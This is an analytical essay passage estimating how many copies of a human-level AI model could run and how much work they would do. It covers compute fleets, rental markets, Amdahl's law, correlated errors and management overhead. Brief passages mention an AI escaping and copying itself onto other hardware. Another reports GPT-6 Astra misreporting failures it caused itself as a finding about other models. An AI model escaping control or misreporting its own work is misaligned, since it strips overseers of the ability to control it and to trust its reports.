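Failed attempts also account for much more of the cost as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent completes half of all four-hour tasks and is equally likely to go wrong in every hour. It would then complete a quarter of eight-hour tasks but only one in 1,024 tasks of 40 hours. Repeating a 40-hour task until it succeeded would take about 1,000 attempts on average. If the cost of each attempt fell 13-fold a year, it would take 2.7 years to offset those extra attempts. An agent that made mistakes a tenth as often would complete half of the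 40-hour tasks on the first attempt.

For long work, reliability therefore matters more than the price of a token, and the five tests don't measure reliability. Tasks that no model can finish also have no cost to track, just as they have no token count. A forecaster who expects the first human-level system to need 100 times the usual inference has good reason to expect the shortage of copies to last longer than the estimated 1.8 years.

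## Which computers would be free to run the copies, and when?

The hardware that trained a model is usually a small part of the hardware that could run it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, at least 17 times as many as it probably used to train GPT-4.5. All the AI chips then running worldwide came to seven to nine times OpenAI's total. Estimates of how many copies could run therefore depend heavily on whether a forecaster counts the training cluster, the developer's whole fleet or the world's chips, and on how soon those chips could be freed from other work.

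### Counting from one training run

A forum post from 2024 set out to count the AGIs that could exist when the first one appears. Its writers, who were taking a course in AI safety, inferred the developer's hardware from the size of the training run. They assumed that a run lasts 100 days. A run of 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP, which they thought possible by 2030, would then need hardware that performs 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. They estimated the compute one AGI needs in four ways, with these results:

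| Assumption | AGIs in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Same ratio of training compute to compute per token as GPT-3 | 7,800 to 90,000 |
| Each AGI needs 10^15 FLOP/s, like a brain | 22 million |
| H100 speeds, for a model 100 times the size of GPT-4 | 20 to 225 million |
| Same compute per token as GPT-4 | 6.1 billion |

The first row is so low because it amounts to the copy formula with the training text fixed at GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. The writers liked this method least. One of the last two rows uses the number of chips a leading company might have in 2030, and the other scales up an estimate of how many tokens ChatGPT was producing in 2024, so neither really starts from the training cluster.

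After dropping the ten highest and ten lowest results, the paper's average is 61 million AGIs. This average mixes different years, so it isn't a forecast for any particular date. The paper also suggests multiplying by 3 because machines don't sleep, by 4 because several projects may reach AGI, and by 2 if developers stop training and use those chips for inference too, which gives about 1.5 billion AGIs.

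They considered starting from a larger stock of hardware but decided against it. They argued that a developer couldn't easily rent more chips because rival companies would be competing for them. A government that built an AGI would probably keep it on its own secure machines. They also cited Epoch AI's finding that developers should divide their compute about equally between training and inference. If so, a developer that kept training would still have as much compute for inference as for training. This supports their method only if a single training run uses all the compute set aside for training, which is rarely the case.

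Amodei also starts from the training hardware in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He repeats a claim from an earlier essay that a developer could reuse the resources that trained a powerful AI to run millions of instances of it, and he writes that this matches projected cluster sizes for about 2027. Each instance would take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. He includes the claim in his definition of powerful AI and doesn't show a calculation.

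A rough calculation suggests that "millions" is reasonable if the developer trains on the whole of a very large data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) forecasts that Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, will have the equivalent of about 1.8 million H100s by early 2027. At 40 per cent utilisation, a site of that size could run 5.5 million copies of a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters, Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026, at 50 tokens per second each. That is fast enough to match Amodei's earlier essay, which based its range on models writing a page in about 20 seconds. Memory limits would lower the number of copies.

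### Would there be money left to run the copies?

A reader of Karnofsky's post about several hundred million copies asked whether the developer could afford to run them. A developer that owns its supercomputer is free to use it once training ends, but one that rents has to keep paying. If a renter had spent 99 per cent of its budget on training, it could buy only about a hundredth as much compute to run the model as it had used to train it.

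Karnofsky accepted that training the first transformative model might use up all of its developer's resources. But he argued that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay at least as much again once it worked. Computing would also keep getting cheaper, so before long someone would have twice the resources needed for training and could use half of them to run a huge number of copies.

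Even in the reader's example, the copies would do about 3 million years of work, a hundredth of the 300 million years that Karnofsky estimated the full training compute could support. Renting a large cluster also costs little compared with what the leading developers now spend. At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 H100s cost $480 million for a 100-day training run, and keeping them for another 100 days to run copies would cost another $480 million. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025.

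OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, but mostly for years at a time. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis, which describes five-year contracts as typical. A developer with such a contract pays for the chips whether or not it is training anything, so when a run ends it can use them to run copies at little extra cost. Losing the chips at the end of a run would mainly be a problem for a small developer that rented a cluster for that run alone.

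### How developers divide their chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five large US developers use for research, training and inference. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak 8-bit speed with that of an H100. The central estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI.

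In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and development and half for inference, or about 900,000 H100-equivalents each by the end of the year. The research share was higher in 2024. Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training.

Final training runs use a fraction of the research half. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) studied MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimated the cost of each company's released models from the models' training compute, likely utilisation and the price of renting chips. Final runs came to about 23 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, compared with the earlier estimate of about a tenth for OpenAI. The estimates are uncertain, but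 OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much on research compute as either company, so the pattern appears at developers of very different sizes.

These percentages are shares of a year's spending, which can be very different from the share of chips in use on a given day. A run that takes half of a developer's research chips for ten weeks uses about a tenth of the developer's research compute for the year. GPT-4.5's training run probably used between a tenth and a quarter of the roughly 390,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2024. A developer may also leave part of a training cluster out of a run. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000.

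"The whole fleet" is harder to define for an AI lab inside a larger company. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Google's own models for business customers. Epoch AI's central estimate is that DeepMind gets 46 per cent of Google's working AI chips. Meta uses perhaps half of its AI compute to choose posts and advertisements. Either company could give its lab more chips. Google would have to take them from paying customers or its own services, and Meta would have to take them from the systems that support its advertising revenue.

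### How the base changes the count

Suppose a developer with OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 has just trained a model on 100,000 H100s. The model has 400 billion active parameters and each copy writes 50 tokens per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 has enough arithmetic capacity for about ten copies, which gives:

| Hardware counted | H100-equivalents | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | 100,000 | 1 million |
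| Half the developer's fleet | 870,000 | 8.7 million |
| Developer's whole fleet | 1.74 million | 17 million |
| Fleets of all five developers | 6.1 million | 61 million |
| All working AI chips | 12 to 16 million | 120 to 160 million |

The world total comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. About 16 million were working by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

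The developer's fleet could run 17 times as many copies as the training cluster, and the world's chips could run 120 to 160 times as many. These multiples would be smaller if the model had trained on a larger cluster. According to Epoch AI, the largest single data centre in June 2025 had about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If a model had trained on all of it, the developer's fleet could run about 6 times as many copies as that data centre, and the world's chips could run 40 to 53 times as many.

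The figures in the lower rows are probably too high, because they are based only on the chips' total arithmetic speed. Older chips with less memory run fewer agents than newer chips with the same total speed, as in the earlier comparison of the H200 and GB300.

### Could a developer rent the rest?

A reader of the 2024 estimate objected to counting only one training run's worth of hardware. A company whose AI could replace skilled remote workers would earn so much from each chip that it could outbid every other customer. It would keep using its profits to rent more chips until AGIs were running on most of the world's hardware. Competition between two such companies wouldn't change the outcome, because the chips would run AGIs whichever company rented them. The same could happen without renting if someone leaked the model's parameters, or if the AI escaped and copied itself.

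The writers replied that the period before this happened could be substantial. Long contracts would tie up some of the chips, and they thought it unclear how fast a developer could get more. They also gave several reasons why AI might stay near human level for a while, including a technical plateau, a government pause, or a war over Taiwan that cut off the supply of new chips. The reader answered that most of these would delay the next model but wouldn't stop the current one from spreading to existing chips.

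The reader is right about that, since a war that halted chip production would leave the existing chips available to rent. A government pause could be different if it also restricted the use of the finished model. But the writers make a good point about speed, and recent deals show how quickly a developer can expand and what slows it down.

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that its competitor xAI had been using. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic also rented part of Colossus 2 and agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for both. Its quarterly spending on compute rose from about $3 billion at the start of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI. A company with a much more profitable model could presumably acquire compute even faster.

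But signing a contract doesn't make the chips available at once. Meta agreed in late 2025 to buy $14.2 billion of computing from the cloud company CoreWeave, and CoreWeave's accounts imply that in early 2026 Meta was still paying at most about a third of the full rate. The price also rises when large customers want more computing. Epoch AI thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI is the most likely reason GPU rental prices rose about 30 per cent in 2026.

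A developer would also have to rent from its competitors. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta have their own frontier labs, though Google still rents chips to Anthropic.

The share of compute left for everyone else may shrink before anyone builds an AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 per cent and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, they will have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. The leading developers' compute would then be close to the world total, so it would matter less which one a forecaster used.

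The reader who raised the objection expected AGIs to stay on their developer's own hardware for only a few months, and doubted that those months would matter much. They would matter if the company used its head start to change the situation permanently. A count based on the developer's own chips is the right one for judging whether it could do that, but the world's chips are a better basis for estimating the effect on employment a few years later.

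### When would the chips be free?

On the day training ends, most of a large developer's chips are already in use. About half are serving customers, and demand is growing so fast that few are likely to be idle. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to generate tokens with a given model is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people use has been growing about tenfold.

The rest of the fleet is running experiments or preparing the next model. A developer with competitors has good reason to start the next training run as soon as the cluster is available. Another reason to keep training, according to the 2024 estimate, is that the first AGI may be very inefficient and a new run could produce a version that needs less compute to run.

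In the worked example, the inference half of the fleet can run 8.7 million copies. Adding the training cluster raises this to 9.7 million, an increase of about 11 per cent. If the cluster is used for the next training run, there is no increase. Most of the change comes from replacing the older model on the chips that already serve customers. If the new model is larger, the total number of copies may fall, but each copy can do more.

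The developer could also stop serving customers on those chips and use them to run copies that work on its own research. It would then lose some of the revenue that pays for the chips, so either investors would have to cover the cost or the research would have to be worth more than the lost sales.

The public may have to wait longer than the developer to run copies of a model. Denain and Wu assume that companies release a model about three months after paying for the compute to develop it. During that time, a developer can use the model internally while the training cluster moves on to other work.

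Some copies could also start work before training ends, if a partly trained model is useful enough. A developer can save the model's parameters partway through a run, as a checkpoint, and run them on other chips while training continues. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with an exponent of 0.35, the part of the error that comes from limited training text is only about 27 per cent higher halfway through a run than at the end. But the checkpoint would still need post-training before it could do useful work, and a small difference in error might matter a lot on difficult tasks.

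### Sudden or gradual?

The rise would be most sudden if the new model could do valuable work that earlier models and its own checkpoints couldn't, and if the developer could switch a large fleet to it at once. Switching to a model that finishes every task using the same compute would increase the work done by a quarter if the old model could finish 80 per cent of the tasks, but would multiply it by 100 if the old model could finish 1 per cent.

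Steady improvement can still produce a jump on long tasks. The agent in the earlier example finishes half of all four-hour tasks and one in 1,024 40-hour tasks. Halving its rate of serious mistakes would let it finish one in 32 of the 40-hour tasks, but would raise its success rate on four-hour tasks only from 50 to 71 per cent. A developer that replaced the old agent across its fleet could, within days, be finishing 32 times as many long projects, even though most users noticed only a modest improvement.

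The rise would be gradual if each model were only a little better than the last, if the first capable model were so expensive to run that few customers wanted it, or if the developer had to wait for new chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, or roughly 12 per cent a month. After an initial switch to the new model, the number of copies would grow at about that rate unless the developer could rent computing power faster or make the model more efficient.

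The simple calculation, in which the training cluster switches to running copies once training ends, best fits a project with no customers and no plans for another model. A government that trained an AGI on its own secure machines and then stopped training might be such a project. It could run the full number of copies as soon as the model was ready, and that number would then stay the same until the government bought more chips.

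## Do a million copies do the work of a million people?

A million copies of a model could do far more than a million people if the work splits into separate pieces and the results are easy to check, but far less if each step depends on the one before. In the conversions so far, an hour of a copy's time counts the same whether ten copies or a million are running. That is reasonable for translating documents but doubtful for scientific research, the job forecasters most often have in mind for the copies.

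### Overtaking researchers by numbers

In 2023, Lukas Finnveden argued that before any one AI system was as good as a human researcher, AI systems would together contribute more to AI research than people do. He started from the calculation, described earlier, in which about a quarter of the world's AI chips spend a year training a compute-optimal model. The same chips can then run that model to generate 23 million tokens per second.

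Finnveden treats this figure as a minimum. As the world acquires more chips, a compute-optimal model trained on a quarter of them for a year needs more text, so the cluster can generate more tokens afterwards. The world should therefore be able to get at least 23 million tokens per second from the first model that is good at research. The figure could be lower if that model learns much more from each token of text, because it could then reach the same ability with less training and a smaller cluster.

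He then compared the 23 million with the number of people doing AI research. By Rose Hadshar's estimate, AI researchers together work nearly 200 years a day, which is equivalent to 73,000 people thinking around the clock. If each token were worth a full second of a researcher's thinking, the AIs would do over 300 times as much research as they do. The AIs would match the researchers if each token were worth about a three-hundredth of a second. Inner speech runs at roughly eight tokens per second, so the model's tokens could be about 40 times less valuable than human ones and the AIs would still match the researchers.

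### Can numbers make up for ability?

Finnveden acknowledges that this assumes numbers or speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. If they can't, people will go on doing nearly all the research until a model is intelligent enough to do it, and AI will then do far more of it than people.

OpenAI's estimated 19 trillion tokens a day in late 2025 come to 220 million per second, almost ten times his minimum. On tasks that GPT-5 could finish, it used roughly 28 to 280 tokens for each second of human work, so its tokens were already valuable enough for the argument. Yet people still led AI research. This suggests that a shortage of tokens wasn't the main obstacle to automating it, although this isn't a fair test, because most of OpenAI's tokens went to customers. Much of research consists of tasks that GPT-5 couldn't finish however many tokens it used.

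The trade-offs Villalobos and Atkinson estimated are consistent with this, since repeated attempts make up for far more training when software can check the answers. In AI research, a test can show whether a program runs faster or a small model makes fewer errors, so many mediocre copies could make progress on such problems by trying things. But no comparable test shows which question is worth a year of study.

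### Work that has to happen in order

A company can make twice as many goods by doubling its workers, machines and land and doing the same thing twice, but research can't be scaled up this way because a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains that more researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

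Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks the usual models of economic growth are wrong to imply that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. The models imply this even though they allow each extra researcher to add less than the one before. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

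Amdahl's law gives the limit on how much extra copies can speed up a single project. If a fraction s of the work must be done in sequence and n copies share the rest equally, the project goes 1/(s + (1 − s)/n) times as fast as it would with one copy. If a tenth of the work is sequential, ten copies finish about five times as fast as one, a thousand finish 9.9 times as fast, and a million finish just under ten times as fast. A developer with a million copies would get more done by spreading them over thousands of projects, if it could find that many worth doing.

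In Trammell's model, useful research effort equals the available labour or the amount that current tools can divide and coordinate, whichever is smaller. These tools, which he calls parallelization technology, include simulators that let engineers test many changes at once and software that lets teams of AI agents work together. He thinks such tools have usually improved fast enough that a lack of researchers has been the main limit on progress. The tools could become the main limit if the number of researchers suddenly grew a thousandfold.

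Much then depends on how fast the tools improve. If they keep up with the growth in research effort, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, progress accelerates more gradually. If they improve only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation could raise the growth rate, but the rate wouldn't keep rising.

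### Research that waits for experiments

Copies of a model that do AI research need chips to test their ideas as well as to run. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* questions the common assumption that a developer would train an AI researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of copies of it on the same machines. If the copies filled the cluster, they would have no chips left for experiments. Experiments, trial runs and unreleased models already took up most of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024.

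Economists often describe two inputs that can only partly replace each other with a formula like this one:

pace of progress = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is research labour and K is compute for experiments, both set to 1 at today's level, and ρ measures how easily one replaces the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a ρ of −0.2, which means that neither input can fully make up for a lack of the other. With compute fixed and labour growing without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the pace approaches 2^5, or 32 times today's. This is close to the maximum of about 30 that Forethought gives. Smaller increases in labour have these effects:

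| Research labour | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Today's level | 1 |
| 10 times | 2.8 |
| 1,000 times | 10 |
| 1 million times | 24 |
| Unlimited | 32 |

A critic of such calculations imagined a world with the same chips as ours but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks at a tenth of the normal speed. People in that world could set Bob's pace to 1, apply the same formula, and conclude that billions of superintelligent AIs would hardly speed up research. That seems absurd, and the error comes from assuming that labour and compute are in balance whenever someone does the calculation. In the real world, compute has grown much faster than the number of researchers, so labour may be scarcer than the equal weights imply. If it is, the ceiling would be higher.

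Another forecaster guesses, from personal judgement and a few polls, that researchers with a tenth of the compute would take about 2.5 times as long to do the same work. The formula gives 3.6. The two figures are fairly close, but both are for a tenfold change in compute, and the ceiling depends on changes of a thousandfold or more, which nobody has observed.

Copies doing research on physical things would probably have to wait even longer. A critic of Karnofsky's scenario, in which hundreds of millions of copies appear around 2036, points out that an invention earns nothing until someone turns it into a product. Engineers have to build and revise prototypes, and new drugs need clinical trials and regulatory approval. Meanwhile, competitors might lobby against the first developer. The critic expects that developer's lead to be short, so many of the copies' designs might not reach the market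 before other companies have similar AI systems. A company with a portfolio of valuable designs could still use them to raise money.

### Identical copies and identical mistakes

Copies of one model have the same parameters and tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell calls this a severe limitation of current AI teams. He writes that it could hold back a team of Anthropic's Fable 5 instances even if each were as clever as Einstein, because a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

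The loss can be large when copies pool their judgement. If n copies each estimate the same quantity and any two of their errors have a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. With r at 0.1, ten copies are as accurate as about five independent estimators, and a million copies are as accurate as ten. The formula applies only when copies answer the same question, so it doesn't cover a million copies translating a million different documents. It does apply when copies review one another's work, because a reviewer with the same blind spot will probably miss the error.

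Artificial networks are much easier to alter than brains, so Trammell expects that different training and experience could eventually make a team of AIs more varied than a human team of the same size. Until then, a developer might learn more by asking a few different models than by adding another thousand copies of one.

### Managing the copies

The same critic of Karnofsky's scenario asks what the manager of a trading firm would do with 100, 1,000 or a million new employees. Someone would have to decide what each one does and who reports to whom. A thousand robots in a mine or a million drones over a city might be fairly easy to direct, but a thousand knowledge workers have to do things in the right order without getting in each other's way. Firms such as investment banks put a lot of effort into organising them.

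If every manager can handle ten subordinates, a million workers need six levels of management and about 111,000 managers. Copies of the model could fill these posts, and managers would make up only about a tenth of all the copies. Passing information up is harder, because each manager has to condense the work of ten others, and after six levels very little of what any one worker found is left. A human at the top could check only a tiny sample of the work.

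The critic accepts that there are ways around the problem. Scientific research may split into modules that need little management, more capable AIs could supervise the rest, and organisations could adapt over several years as weaker systems arrive. AIs should also be easier to coordinate than people in some respects. According to Trammell, a new copy can start with the same parameters and context as the others, so it doesn't need years of education or an introduction to the project. Copies can also exchange code and experimental records directly. He expects a large, one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. Copies presumably won't leave to found rival companies either, which would help progress a great deal in some growth models.

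### Speed and working hours

A copy that never stops works 4.6 times as many hours as a full-time employee, so a million such copies work as many hours as 4.6 million employees. Each copy may also work faster than a person, which is especially valuable for sequential work because adding workers can't shorten it.

One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* describes a test by Epoch AI in which Anthropic's Opus 4.7 worked on its own for 14 hours and built a software package that would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours of work, so the model worked about 6 to 49 times as fast as the engineer. In calendar time, which includes the engineer's nights and weekends off, it was 24 to 204 times as fast. Software is a favourable case because an agent can run its code and find out at once whether it works.

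Faster thinking speeds up research less when the work depends on slow experiments. If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for results, thinking 50 times as fast doesn't quite double its pace.

Copies can also cooperate in ways that people can't. Finnveden imagines an AI that splits into ten copies, explores ten lines of thought, merges with all ten in mind, and repeats the process. He was unsure how much this would add. The simplest way for today's models to do this is to have every copy read what the others wrote. If ten copies write 2,000 tokens each, every copy can easily read all 20,000 before the next round. A million copies would produce 2 billion tokens per round, far more than any of them could read, so a large group would again need some way to select and summarise what its members wrote.

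### Can copies share what they learn?

In his 2023 forecast, Steinhardt estimated that developers could have at least a million copies of a model learning in parallel at human speed by 2030. That would amount to about 2,700 years of learning a day (he gives 2,500). People have to teach what they learn to others one by one, but if copies could combine the changes that learning makes to their parameters, each would know everything the others had learned.

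Developers already combine learning in this way when they train a model. Different groups of chips process different pieces of text, and each calculates how the parameters should change. Software averages the changes and updates every group's parameters before the next step. The method works because the groups start each step with identical parameters and learn only a little before combining their results.

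Combining copies that have learned separately for months is much harder. Each copy's parameters will have moved in a different direction, and an adjustment that helps one copy can spoil something another has learned. Averaging the copies' changes after every step avoids this, but then the million copies share a single course of learning. More copies make each averaged change more accurate, but beyond a certain point the extra accuracy hardly helps. A million copies would therefore learn faster than one, but probably not a million times as fast.

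A reader of Steinhardt's forecast thought the figure of 2,500 years of learning a day was misleading for a different reason. People who study a subject look for what they don't know, follow a question for years and connect it with other things. A model trained on users' feedback learns only to give good answers to the questions it gets, and people mostly ask about things they expect it to do well. The reader agreed that a model might gain a great deal of knowledge this way, but didn't think it made sense to measure that knowledge in human years.

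This kind of learning would also require developers to run models differently, since a model's parameters normally stay fixed during inference. Copies can leave notes for one another, but a new skill that notes can't convey requires more training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models get better at a hard task by attempting it, and concluded that AI seems to struggle to learn from experience. One board game is narrow evidence, but the benchmark tests the ability that would make a million copies' experience worth sharing.

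*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* bases a long timeline on this weakness. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) It argues that the first AGIs, which it expects around 2028 to 2032, will reason quickly but learn slowly, so they may have no great advantage over people in inventing an AI that learns efficiently. In that case, it wouldn't be too surprising if nothing fundamentally new appeared until 2040 to 2050. On this view, a breakthrough could still come earlier, at any time, and the available compute would then let the new design spread very fast.

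### What many agents achieved in 2026

Trammell writes that the limits on parallel research have "barely been studied", and proposes a controlled experiment to measure them. Growing numbers of agents would work on the same well-defined task, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and the experiment would measure how much they achieved in a fixed time. The results would show when extra agents begin to repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination software delays that point. The experiment would also have to distinguish slowdowns caused by crowding from those that occur because improvements get harder to find as a project advances.

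Companies that run many agents provide less direct evidence. In 2026, Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once. If they ran continuously, they would run for as many hours as 137,000 full-time employees work. Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though Anthropic used its own models for these ratings. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research.

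The share of work that Claude led may explain much of this. If agents did 26 per cent of the work and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go at most 35 per cent faster. To double the pace, agents would have to do half of the work. The true effect could be larger, because agents also help with the work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise the agents. The number of agents is a poor guide to the pace of research while people still have to do most of the work.

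Quality is a further limit. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which the researchers graded models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, using the standards they would apply to a colleague. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. The researchers count this as failure because they would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if a person had submitted it.

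The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. A thousand copies with the same weakness could have repeated the mistake, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. Epoch AI wrote in October 2026 that AI could not yet automate AI research but would claim that it could.

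But the gap can close quickly for a single task. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Once a model can do a task well enough, extra copies are useful in proportion to how much of that task there is to do.

Automation of freelance work is at an earlier stage. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare their work with a paid professional's. When the test came out, the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Fable 5, about twice the 8.3 per cent for Opus 4.8. Better software around the models accounts for some of the improvement.

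At a success rate of 15.8 per cent, a client has to check about six projects to find one that is good enough. If checking a project takes a tenth as long as doing it, the checking takes up 63 per cent of the human time that each acceptable project was supposed to save. A million copies would produce many acceptable projects, but finding them would require a very large number of people. At a success rate of 50 per cent, checking would take up only a fifth of the time saved.
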